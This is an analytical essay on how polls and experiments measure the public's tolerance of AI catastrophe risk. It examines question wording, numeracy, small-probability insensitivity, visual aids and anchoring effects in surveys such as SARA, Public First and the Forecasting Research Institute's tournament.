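Noetel's article doesn't print the questions or answer options, or describe the sampling and weighting. It gives no time period for the 5%, 0.5% and 1% risks. It doesn't define "catastrophic", though it mentions biological weapons and nuclear strikes among forecasters' fears. A respondent thinking of a million deaths would have been judging a very different tradeoff from one thinking of extinction.

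With 933 people, the margin of error for a result near 50% is about 3.2 percentage points even if the sample was random, so "half" could be a small majority or a small minority of Australians. Sampling error could not plausibly explain the 80% and 94% majorities. If those results are misleading, the cause is more likely to be the wording or the kind of person who joins a survey panel.

### What the bargains reveal

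Of the questions in these surveys, the 1% question comes closest to measuring the highest risk people would accept. Suppose each respondent has a limit on the risk they would take in exchange for a solved climate and 20 more years of life. If half refuse at 1%, the median limit for this bargain is about 1%. The limit for an ordinary AI product would presumably be much lower, since no company is offering benefits that large.

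But asking about a single probability can't show whether people were responding to its size. The researchers could have tested this by randomly offering each respondent a risk of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. If half had refused in every group, the median of 1% would only reflect the number the researchers chose.

Refusing the bargain implies a strong view about how bad the catastrophe would be. Let p be its probability, L the loss if it happens, and B the benefit if it doesn't. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities will accept the bargain if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L. If the half who refuse at a risk of 1% weigh outcomes this way, they would have to think the catastrophe is at least 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. Someone who counts the loss of every future generation could well think this.

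Refusing a 1% risk would be strange for somebody who cared only about living longer. Take a person with 40 years left to live, and assume the catastrophe would kill them immediately. A 1% risk takes away 0.4 years of life on average, while the 20-year extension adds 19.8 years. This person should accept any risk below 1 in 3, the point at which the average loss and gain are both about 13.3 years. So the people who refused 1% were probably thinking about their families or humanity as a whole, unless they rejected gambles with human survival on principle. Some may not have believed in the reward. Others may have expected medicine and clean energy to provide much of it anyway.

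A person who finds any risk of extinction unacceptable would still support a ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, so support for the delay doesn't show that 0.5% is low enough. It does show that the respondent would rather wait ten years than run an extra 4.5 percentage points of risk, or 0.45 points for each year of waiting. If the 50-year delay brought the same reduction, which Noetel's article doesn't specify, its supporters would be waiting a year for each 0.09-point reduction.

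This calculation assumes that people dislike waiting. But roughly 30% of Australians opposed AI development in 2024, and they may want a delay even if it doesn't reduce the risk. To separate dislike of AI from dislike of risk, researchers could offer a random group the same ten-year delay with no reduction in risk. If 50% supported it, only 30 of the 80 percentage points of support would be due to the lower risk.

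Majority support for a 50-year delay fits both explanations. Most Australian adults would be dead or very old by the end of it, so those who support it are giving up nearly all the personal benefits of advanced AI. They might do so for their grandchildren's safety, or because they don't expect advanced AI to benefit them.

### Airline safety and a 1% gamble

The SARA finding that 94% want aviation-level safety looks hard to reconcile with its finding that half don't refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% gave both answers (94 + 50 − 100). Noetel puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight. A per-flight risk is different from a one-off 1% gamble, but a plane with a 1% chance of crashing would not meet airline standards.

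Some of the 44% may not have accepted the gamble either. Half wouldn't accept it, but if the question had a "not sure" option, some of the other half may have chosen that instead of accepting. Still, uncertainty probably doesn't explain the whole overlap.

Both answers could be sincere and consistent, because only the gamble came with a large reward. Someone who would normally refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing might board it to escape a war. Similarly, someone could want AI companies to meet airline safety standards in general but make an exception for a technology that fixed the climate and added 20 years to everyone's life.

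Respondents may also have understood "the safety standards of commercial aviation" as a way of regulating an industry rather than as a probability. Few passengers know the risk per flight, but most know that planes are inspected and crashes are investigated. Other SARA answers support this interpretation. In 2025, 9 in 10 Australians said that safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would increase their trust in AI. A similar share in 2024 wanted a national regulator for AI like the one for drugs and medical devices. Only 23% in 2025 trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety, so the 94% who "expect" airline standards presumably meant that AI should meet them rather than that it will.

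If respondents meant this, the 94% is good evidence that Australians want strict regulation but poor evidence that they want the risk kept to 1 in 30 million. That would weaken Noetel's use of the figure to argue that AI is thousands of times riskier than the public will accept.

The two questions may also have brought different technologies to mind. "AI systems" could suggest a chatbot that gives medical advice or software that drives a car, and people could reasonably expect either to be as safe as flying. An AI that solves climate change, by contrast, sounds like a future invention.

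It is also possible that people chose aviation because it is a familiar example of safety, and that 1% sounded small enough not to refuse. Neither answer would then express a limit on acceptable risk, so the two would not need to be reconciled.

### Pausing, slowing down and staying ahead

Three pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI development in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. CBS News published its poll on 18 September, and Quinnipiac published its national poll of adults on 30 September. None of the pollsters gave respondents a probability, but in several questions they asked whether respondents would give something up for safety.

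The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported one Public First question, about competition with other countries, in its Chinese-language article *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). The wording below is translated back into English, so it is approximate. Sputnik's figures for the pause question match those in the English-language coverage.

| Source | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
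| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until somebody can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| The Express Tribune | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Sputnik | Let the US fall behind to make systems safer, or take the risk to stay ahead | 43% fall behind, 37% take the risk |

The share who want to halt development depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Public First made people choose between pausing and continuing, and nearly half chose to pause. Quinnipiac also let respondents choose to slow down, and only 30% wanted to stop. The two polls would agree if 18 points of the 47% who chose "slow down" would have chosen a pause when slowing down wasn't an option, so opinion didn't necessarily change in the two weeks between them. CBS News's finding that Americans want to slow AI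 but not stop it also fits this pattern.

The reasons attached to the answers could also affect which one people choose. "Good enough" is a reason to pause that has little to do with danger. Someone who sees no need for better chatbots than today's could choose it while thinking that the risk of catastrophe is tiny.

Support for safety also shrinks as questions become more concrete about what people would have to give up. Almost everyone supports safety standards that might slow development by some unstated amount. Safety leads by 17 percentage points when it means giving up the benefits of more advanced AI, and by 6 when it means falling behind other countries. The margin of error on the 6-point lead is about 4 points, so the lead is probably real but small. The questions also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the argument in *Acceptable Risk* that people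 judge options rather than risks, since falling behind a rival is a very different option from waiting a little longer for a better product.

The 37% who would take the risk to stay ahead didn't say how large a risk they had in mind. SARA's delay question is better in this respect because it states both how much risk people would avoid and how long they would have to wait.

### Belief and tolerance in the September polls

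In its poll, Public First also asked Americans how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Of the respondents, 17% thought this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. According to Sputnik, another 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The question used words instead of numbers and had no deadline, so these answers can't be turned into probabilities.

They can still be compared with the answers about a pause. While 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of Americans saw such a risk and didn't choose to pause. These people may not all tolerate the risk. In the same poll, 21% chose neither pausing nor continuing, and some people may doubt that a pause would work, perhaps because other countries would carry on.

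The same difficulty arises when comparing voters by the candidate they chose. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk and 58% wanted a pause. Among Donald Trump's voters, the figures were 60% and 44%. Unless a pollster asks both groups to assume the same probability, nobody can tell whether Harris voters are less tolerant of the risk or just think it is higher.

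Some respondents also doubt that the danger is real. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful. Someone in the second group may not think there is a risk of extinction, so choosing to continue doesn't mean they accept one.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, but only 30% wanted to stop development. So at least 23% expected net harm but didn't choose to stop. Many of them may hope that slower development would prevent the harm. Respondents may also have had different dangers in mind. 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. A person who mainly fears terrorists might want strict controls on who can use AI rather than slower development.

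### How the answer options can create a majority

Some pollsters ask whether the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, which sounds like a tolerance question without the numbers. In a 2026 survey by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 64% said the risks outweigh the benefits and 34% said the opposite. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) dates that result to March and reports that the share who said the risks outweigh the benefits was 65% in an update published in November, up from 52% in 2024. The one-point rise since March is too small to show that the September controversy changed Australian opinion.

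*Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a survey published in February by the advocacy group Safe AI Campaign, found that only 46% think the risks outweigh the benefits. Its summary says that "most" Australians think so, which 46% doesn't support. Opinion probably didn't change enough in a month or two to explain the gap between 46% and 64%. Lowy's two answers add up to 98%, so almost everyone took a side. The campaign's survey may have offered a middle answer or made it easier for respondents to say they were unsure.

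People also had to take sides in SARA's questions about regulation. 74% of Australians worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 26% that it would regulate too much. The two figures add up to 100%, so people who expected the government to get it about right, or who had never thought about it, were still counted as worried. On a separate question, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Someone who wanted both about equally might have chosen managing risks, and would be counted the same as someone who wanted a ban.

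A tolerability scale avoids some of this by offering four labels, but the middle ones are tempting. Someone unsure about a 1 in 10,000 risk can choose "tolerable" as a compromise between accepting and rejecting it. If the analyst then combines "acceptable" and "tolerable" into one group, they count that unsure person as part of a majority willing to put up with the risk.

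## Can people tell very small probabilities apart?

A tolerability scale works only if people's answers depend on the probability. Someone who would reject a 1 in 100 risk of AI catastrophe but tolerate a 1 in 1,000,000 risk has to notice that the second risk is 10,000 times smaller and think that the difference matters. Research on rare disasters suggests that people often ignore probabilities. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment on risky business decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for any information about probabilities. In another group, which received precise probabilities without asking, fewer than 20% used the word "probability" when thinking aloud.

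Some people ignore a probability because they can't read the notation. Others can read it but don't know whether 1 in 10,000 is a lot. Survey designers can help with both problems, but they can't help, and shouldn't try to, when someone understands the number and thinks any chance of human extinction is too high.

### Numeracy

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, which in research on risk mostly means fractions, percentages and probabilities. Psychologists measure it with short tests. UBC Sauder's *Numeracy* lists versions with 3, 11 and 15 questions. In one question from the longest version, a student's chance of having to answer a question in class is 1% in the first week and doubles every week, and test-takers have to work out the chance in week 7 (64%). In an easier kind of question, they convert a 1 in 1,000 chance to a percentage (0.1%).

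Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, gave the 11-question test to more than 5,000 Dutch adults. The average score was 75% and the median was nine out of eleven, so most people can manage simple conversions, though a minority did much worse.

People have more trouble with tiny fractions. In an American survey about paying for safety, 32% of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. Krupnick and co-authors cite this result in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), and add that surveys can largely avoid the problem by using the same denominator throughout. A tolerability scale could show 10,000 in a million, 100 in a million and 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. This gets awkward if the scale goes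 down to 1 in a billion, because the largest risk then becomes 10 million in a billion.

### Why a lone small number is hard to judge

Many people know that 1 in 10,000 is less than 1 in 100 but couldn't say whether 1 in 10,000 is a high risk for a chemical plant. The psychologist Christopher Hsee uses the term "evaluability" to mean how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad without comparing it to anything. Most adults can evaluate a temperature of 35°C on its own, but hardly anyone can evaluate an annual accident risk that way.

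Kunreuther and colleagues recount an experiment that shows how far this can distort judgment. One group valued airport safety equipment that would save 150 lives. Other groups valued equipment that would save a percentage of 150 lives, between 85% and 98%. Each group saw only one version. The groups with percentages above 90% gave higher values than the group whose equipment would save all 150, so people valued saving 98% of the lives, or 147, more than saving all of them. It is hard to say whether 150 lives is a lot for a piece of airport equipment, but 98% is obviously close to perfect.

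Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested what context people need to judge small risks. They told participants how likely a serious accident was at a chemical facility, compared this with risks such as death in a car accident, and checked whether participants could judge which plants were safer. They concluded that people need fairly rich context, including comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale. A survey that states only a 1 in 10,000 chance of AI catastrophe doesn't provide that context.

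Asking about several probabilities in a row lets respondents compare the risks, but it also makes their answers harder to interpret. Suppose a respondent labels 1 in 100 "unacceptable", 1 in 10,000 "intolerable" and 1 in a million "tolerable". This person may have real thresholds in mind, or may just have ranked the three risks and spread the labels over them. If they only ranked the risks, they would have given the same three labels, in the same order, to risks of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million.

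Economists use internal scope tests, in which the same person judges risks of different sizes, and external scope tests, in which different people each judge one size. The external test is much harder to pass because nobody sees the other numbers, so passing it is better evidence that people respond to the size of a risk and not just to its rank.

The time period over which a risk is stated can also change how people respond. According to *High Stakes Decision Making*, managers take an earthquake risk far more seriously when it is described as 1 in 4 over the 25-year life of a plant than as 1 in 100 each year. These are nearly the same risk, since 1 − 0.99²⁵ is about 22%. The review recommends using longer periods to make people pay attention, which is reasonable for earthquake protection. But in a survey of how much risk people will accept, the designer's choice of period can make people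 more or less tolerant.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

Surveys that ask people to name a probability themselves can get too many answers of 50, which researchers call a "50 blip". Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, found that people may write "50" to express the phrase "fifty-fifty chance" without meaning 50%. In everyday speech, "fifty-fifty" often just means "who knows?".

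In the Dutch study, Bruine de Bruin and Carman tried to get rid of the blip. They asked 18 questions about the chances of events such as dying within ten years or catching flu, and randomly assigned people to answer by typing a number or clicking on a line running from 0% to 100%. The answers 0%, 50% and 100% made up 31% of typed responses but only 5% of clicks. Part of this drop is an artefact, because the computer recorded clicks to two decimal places and a click at 50.3% didn't count as 50%. After rounding to whole numbers, the figures were 32% and 15%. People with low numeracy typed these three answers more often than others did, but this gap almost disappeared among people who clicked.

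People who answer 50% because they have no idea can badly distort an average when the other answers are small. Suppose 80 out of 100 respondents put the risk of AI catastrophe at 5%, and the other 20 don't know and write 50. The mean is 14%, almost three times the estimate of those who had an opinion, while the median is still 5%. If the question was about the highest risk people would accept, the analyst would also count those 20 as accepting a 50% chance of catastrophe.

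Replacing the numbers with words doesn't solve this. In an experiment with 1,202 participants, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that people distinguished low from high probabilities better with numbers, or with numbers and words together, than with words alone. The fifty-fifty blip, an excess of fifty-fifty answers, was also larger with words alone.

### Paying to reduce a small risk

Economists have tested reactions to small risks for decades, because governments want to know how much people value safety. They might ask how much somebody would pay for an air bag that lowers their yearly risk of death by a stated amount. Standard theory predicts that the payment should be roughly proportional to the reduction, as long as both are small:

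payment ≈ V × reduction in risk

V is constant for each person because a reduction of 10 in 10,000 amounts to two successive reductions of 5 in 10,000. A buyer who has paid $100 for the first is barely poorer or safer than before, so the second should be worth almost another $100.

*Valuation of Risks to Human Health Insensitivity to Magnitude* (Hammitt and Graham, 1997) reports two national telephone surveys of about 1,000 Americans each. Interviewers asked whether respondents would pay a given price for a safety measure, then asked about a higher or lower price depending on the answer. Different respondents heard about risk reductions of different sizes, which makes this an external test. The table combines one of these results with two comparisons from Hammitt and Graham's air-bag research and an older British study of bus safety by Jones-Lee and co-authors. The Environmental Law Institute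 volume reports the air-bag comparisons and cites the bus study.

| Safety measure | Reductions compared | Predicted rise in payment | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air bag | 5 and 10 in 10,000 | 100% | 23% |
| Air bag, higher starting risk | 10 and 15 in 10,000 | 50% | 6% |
| Safer food | one ten times the other | 900% | none |
| Safer bus trip | 1 and 7 in 100,000 | 600% | no significant difference |

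In the first air-bag comparison, doubling the risk reduction multiplied the amount people said they would pay by 1.23. If that pattern held over a wider range, people would pay only about four times as much for a reduction 100 times as large. This extrapolation shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows roughly how little the answers vary with the size of the reduction.

Insurance studies have found even less sensitivity to probability. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found that raising the probability of a loss by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay for cover. The probabilities were ambiguous, meaning that participants didn't get an exact figure. How worried people were mattered much more than how likely they thought the loss was. The probability of an AI catastrophe is also extremely ambiguous, so this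 result is discouraging for tolerability scales.

However, payments are an indirect way to measure whether people understand a probability. Krupnick and co-authors point out that hardly anyone is used to buying a stated amount of risk reduction. A driver may know that seat belts save lives without having any idea what a 1 in 10,000 reduction should cost. They could see that one risk is twice another and still name a similar price for both. Labeling a risk doesn't require naming a price, so people might do better on a tolerability scale.

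One of Hammitt and Graham's own results supports this. They also fixed the price and looked for the risk reduction at which a respondent would find the device just worth buying. For car safety, this version consistently showed the sensitivity that the ordinary version missed. It is also closer to a tolerability scale, because the respondent reacts to different risks instead of different prices. Still, confusion about money doesn't explain why 32% put two small risks in the wrong order.

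### Dividing a budget among existential risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, gave people a task about human survival that didn't require them to put a price on safety. Each participant played the director of an organisation and divided $100 million among projects to prevent three possible catastrophes. The aim was to minimise the chance that any of the three catastrophes happened.

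The correct answer isn't obvious, because one extinction is enough. If the catastrophes are independent, the probability of surviving all of them is the product of the separate survival probabilities. With chances of 90%, 80% and 50%, humanity survives all three with a probability of 36%. In symbols, the director wants to maximise the product of

sᵢ + aᵢ × vᵢ

over all the risks, where sᵢ is the present chance of surviving risk i, vᵢ is the share of the budget spent on it, and aᵢ is the improvement that the whole budget would buy.

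When probabilities are multiplied together, the effect of raising one depends on the factor by which it grows. Elga and colleagues give an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, even though the second improvement adds eight times as many percentage points. The first makes the chance of surviving both 9% × 40% = 3.6%, and the second makes it 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

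The optimal split depends on the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ, which Elga and colleagues call complacency. A risk has low complacency if humanity is unlikely to survive it or if spending reduces it efficiently, and such a risk should get more of the budget. If k risks get any money, each should receive 1/k of the budget plus the average complacency of those k risks minus its own.

If two risks have survival chances of 30% and 50%, and spending the whole budget on either would add 40 percentage points, their complacencies are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which average 1. The first risk should get 0.5 + 0.25, or 75% of the money, and the second 25%. That raises both survival chances to 60%, for an overall chance of 36%. An even split gives 50% × 70% = 35%, and spending everything on the second risk gives 30% × 90% = 27%.

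Participants spread their money too evenly. On a measure of evenness that runs from 0 (everything on one risk) to about 1.10 (three equal shares), the optimal answers averaged 0.83 and the participants' answers 1.03. Participants responded fairly well to how much a project would achieve, but poorly to how likely humanity already was to survive each catastrophe. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model that gives each of these two considerations a weight. The participants' weight on what money could achieve was 80% of the weight that best reproduced the optimal answers, but their weight on existing survival chances was only 27% of the corresponding weight.

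The 2,072 participants came from two experiments, one with 783 people and the other with two groups of 797 and 492. In the second experiment, Elga and colleagues described everything as the chance of avoiding disaster, and they also showed one group the factor by which full funding would multiply that chance. Neither change improved the answers. Showing the factor seems to have made the task more confusing, since 59% of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups. The 2,072 includes only people who passed the check, so the general public might do worse.

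These experiments are weaker evidence about very small probabilities than they first appear, because the survival chances ranged from 1% to 99%, and someone could understand 4% and 40% but not think of multiplying them. Participants also clearly used some of the numbers. The results are a better warning about surveys that ask people to combine several risks or compare ways of reducing them. Elga and colleagues suggest showing people complete spending plans, each with its effect on the overall risk, so that nobody has to multiply.

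### A 2023 poll on extinction

In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults an open question about the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It adjusted the results to match the US population. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. An estimated 13% of the population would answer exactly zero.

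A journalist could have cited the poll to report that Americans put the risk at 1%, 15% or 26%. A percentage box also makes very small probabilities awkward to enter. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would have to write 0.0001%, and many such people probably wrote 0 or 1 instead.

In an earlier poll, Rethink Priorities had offered verbal answers instead, and about 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". If opinion hadn't changed and both questions covered the same period, at least 16% of Americans would have called extinction "not at all likely" while giving it a probability of 15% or more (66 + 50 − 100). Some of the gap may come from different deadlines or from news about AI between the polls. But news is unlikely to explain most of it, because the share of people worried about AI in their daily lives barely changed from April to June.

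Rethink Priorities warned that people who answer in percentages may not properly understand what those percentages imply, and that the wording and answer options could strongly affect their answers. The public gave far lower answers when the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament asked for odds instead of percentages.

A co-author of the Australian SARA surveys also said in an online discussion that most people aren't good at calibrating probabilities between 0.001% and 10%, and admitted to the same weakness. That range spans a factor of 10,000 and includes every risk in SARA's 2025 bargains. If someone is well calibrated, events they give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Poor calibration is a bigger problem for polls that ask how likely extinction is than for SARA's tolerance questions, because someone who forecasts badly may still see that 5% is worse than 0.5% when a survey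 states both.

### Pictures and magnified scales

People do much better with some kinds of help. In *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) asked Americans how much they would pay for a side-impact air bag. They told some participants that it would lower their yearly risk of dying in a crash by 0.5 in 10,000, and others that it would lower it by 1 in 10,000. Before the telephone interview, the researchers mailed most participants a linear risk scale, a logarithmic risk scale, or a large sheet with 25,000 dots. The rest got no visual aid.

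The Environmental Law Institute volume contains the preliminary results from 1,104 interviews. If payments were proportional to the reduction in risk, people offered the larger reduction would pay twice as much. The 95% ranges below follow from the published standard errors.

| Visual aid | Payment for the larger reduction, as a multiple of payment for the smaller | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
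| Linear scale | 1.37 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| Logarithmic scale | 1.65 | 1.1 to 2.4 |
| 25,000 dots | 1.92 | 1.3 to 2.9 |

This is an external test, and the people with dots came close to the theoretical answer. The ranges overlap a lot, so the order of the three aids could be partly luck. The difference between dots and no aid is only borderline significant. In their final analysis, Corso and colleagues found that payments responded to the size of the reduction with all three aids but not without one. They were consistent with proportionality for the logarithmic scale and the dots, but not for the linear scale.

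People have reacted sensibly in other survey research too. Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues (2001), in *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions*, found that people in both Canada and the United States would pay more for larger reductions in their risk of death. So insensitivity to small risks depends a good deal on how researchers present the numbers, and isn't a fixed limit of the human mind.

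Dots become impractical for the smallest risks on a tolerability scale. A risk of 1 in 10,000 covers two and a half dots on the sheet, but showing 1 in a million as a single dot would take 40 sheets, and 1 in a billion would take 40,000. A logarithmic scale fits all of these on one page. Corso and colleagues also marked their scales with familiar events of known probability, such as a fatal lightning strike at 2 in 10 million. These reference events may have helped people understand the scale, but they can also influence answers.

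Surveys that ask for a probability can enlarge the bottom of the scale. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2000), in *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance*, designed a line from 0% to 100% with a magnifying glass over the part below 1%. The median estimate of a person's chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets was 1 in 100 on an ordinary line and 1 in 100,000 on the line with the magnifier. Estimates for likely events, such as catching a cold in the next year, didn't change. People found a "1 in X" scale very difficult to use.

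Critics objected that the magnifier pushes people towards low answers, because a magnifying glass over the bottom of the scale suggests that the right answer is there. For sextuplets, this push is clearly in the right direction, since far fewer than one person in a hundred has them. But nobody knows the right answer for AI catastrophe, so if answers drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the magnifier may have let people express what they thought, or they may have followed the hint.

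*Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer, 2011) used questions about swine flu to test a version of the scale that avoids most of the hint. Everyone first answered on an ordinary scale, and only people who chose an answer between 0% and 1% then saw the enlarged part. The extra detail reduced the number of 0% answers and made the estimates better predictors of people's attitudes and reported behaviour, whereas random answers on the enlarged part would have made them worse predictors.

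Researchers could cheaply test whether respondents to an AI survey react to the size of a probability by randomly showing each person a risk of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. With 500 people per group, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points in the share who reject the risk would be unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers could then repeat the test with a logarithmic scale on the screen. If the two groups gave the same answers, the researchers would still need to ask respondents which risk is larger and roughly by how much, because people who reject every risk of extinction on principle would answer the same way as people who don't understand the numbers.

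## What happens when people judge a probability by something familiar?

Recognition-based anchoring is a label for judging a probability by its likeness to a familiar number, event or industry instead of by its size. A person who can't tell whether 1 in 10,000 is a large risk can still notice what it resembles. "One in a million" is an everyday phrase for something that practically never happens, 1% looks like about the smallest possible percentage, and flying is the standard example of something that sounds dangerous but isn't. Such associations could plausibly distort answers about AI catastrophe, but this is not an established finding, and no published study appears to have tested it on a tolerability scale.

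In ordinary anchoring, a number people have just seen pulls their estimates toward it, even if they don't associate it with anything familiar. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number where it stopped, then asked for their own estimates. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, though participants could see that the number was arbitrary. In recognition-based anchoring, what the number stands for should matter too. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing one group only the figure "1 in 300,000" and telling another group that this is the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. If both groups gave similar answers, ordinary anchoring would be enough to explain them.

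The similarly named recognition heuristic is a different idea. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, proposed that when people recognise only one of two things, they infer that it scores higher on whatever they are comparing. German students were better than American students at saying whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants, because many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego. The heuristic works only for someone who hasn't heard of one of the options, whereas a survey respondent who compares AI with flying has heard of both and uses the reputation of one to answer a question about the other.

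Researchers can easily test whether a number's familiarity affects people's answers. A risk of 1 in 900,000 is only 11% larger than a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, so hardly anyone's limit should fall between them. If many more people in a large sample tolerated the smaller risk, they would be responding to the familiar phrase "one in a million".

### From 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million

The most striking evidence on familiar comparisons comes from a survey of what people believe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants spent four months forecasting and debating threats to humanity. Some were experts on subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting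 Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to about 5,000 or fewer.

The organisers recruited ordinary people through an online platform for comparison. The tournament's working paper, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), reports that 912 college graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, said in a podcast interview that this made him wonder whether the organisers had learned anything by asking the specialists (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

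The organisers then surveyed the same sample again. This time they first showed people ten reference events with their probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of each catastrophe.

| Event by 2100 | First survey (percentage) | Follow-up ("1 in X" after ten examples) | Second median is smaller by a factor of |
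|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For AI, the factor is 30,000,000 ÷ 50 = 600,000, which is far larger than the disagreements among specialists. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. In a later project, the institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, and their estimates, 25% and 0.1% respectively, differed by a factor of 250.

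The two medians can't both describe what this group believed. Extinction caused by AI is 6,000 times as likely as dying from lightning if its probability is 2%, but 100 times less likely than dying from lightning if its probability is 1 in 30 million. Most respondents presumably didn't know the figure for lightning when they took the first survey, so they wouldn't have noticed what their answers implied.

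But the median for AI hardly changed as a share of the median for all causes, going from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the follow-up. People seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how much of the danger comes from AI, but almost no idea of where either risk belongs on the scale from 0 to 1. This is a problem for anyone who wants a numerical limit from the public, because a limit is a position on that scale.

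### The format, the examples or the second asking?

In the follow-up, the organisers both changed the response format and added the examples. People were also answering for the second time. Someone who gets the same question again, now with a list of probabilities attached, may reasonably conclude that something was wrong with their first answer.

Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One blamed the format, arguing that everyday percentages mostly fall between 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, so someone who thinks AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely writes a percentage that is small by everyday standards. The commenter said odds instead remind people of lotteries, where a small chance is one in a million. Another commenter expected the examples to matter more and offered a small bet on it. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity,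 said the size of the effect had surprised the team, who hadn't thought much about this kind of framing when they designed the tournament.

Karger tells an anecdote in the interview that fits the format explanation. A journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan wanted to err on the side of optimism and, as Karger remembers it, settled on about 15%. That number can seem low as a percentage, but few people would call a 1 in 7 chance of extinction optimistic.

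There is also evidence that the choice of examples affects people's answers. In further work, Karger's team removed the least likely events from the list and found that several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thought these people might be very badly calibrated, or might just want to say the risk is very low. In either case, their answer means "as unlikely as anything you've shown me", and the researcher's choice of list determines the number. The same opinion becomes 1 in 300,000 if the list stops at lightning, or 1 in 10 million if it includes the chance of a newborn becoming president.

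An experiment with four groups could separate the two causes. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one response format, with or without the examples, and ask only once, which also removes the problem of the second asking. The medians in this table for AI-caused extinction come from the existing surveys, and the other two cells are empty:

| Response format | No examples | Ten examples |
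|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1 in 50 | not known |
| "1 in X" | not known | 1 in 30 million |

Suppose the group with "1 in X" and no examples gave a median of 1 in 1,000. Changing the format would then have divided the answer by 20, and adding the examples would have divided it by another 30,000. The group with percentages and examples can be used to check whether the examples have the same effect in both formats. If they again divided the answer by 30,000, that group's median would be 1 in 1.5 million, or about 0.00007%. If the median were much higher, the examples would lower answers mainly when people can write "1 in X", perhaps because few respondents are willing to type four zeros after a decimal point.

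The existing sample of 912 people would have been large enough to split into four groups of 228. Even if individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the difference between two groups' medians would have a margin of error of about 0.7 orders of magnitude, compared with the 5.8 orders of magnitude to be explained.

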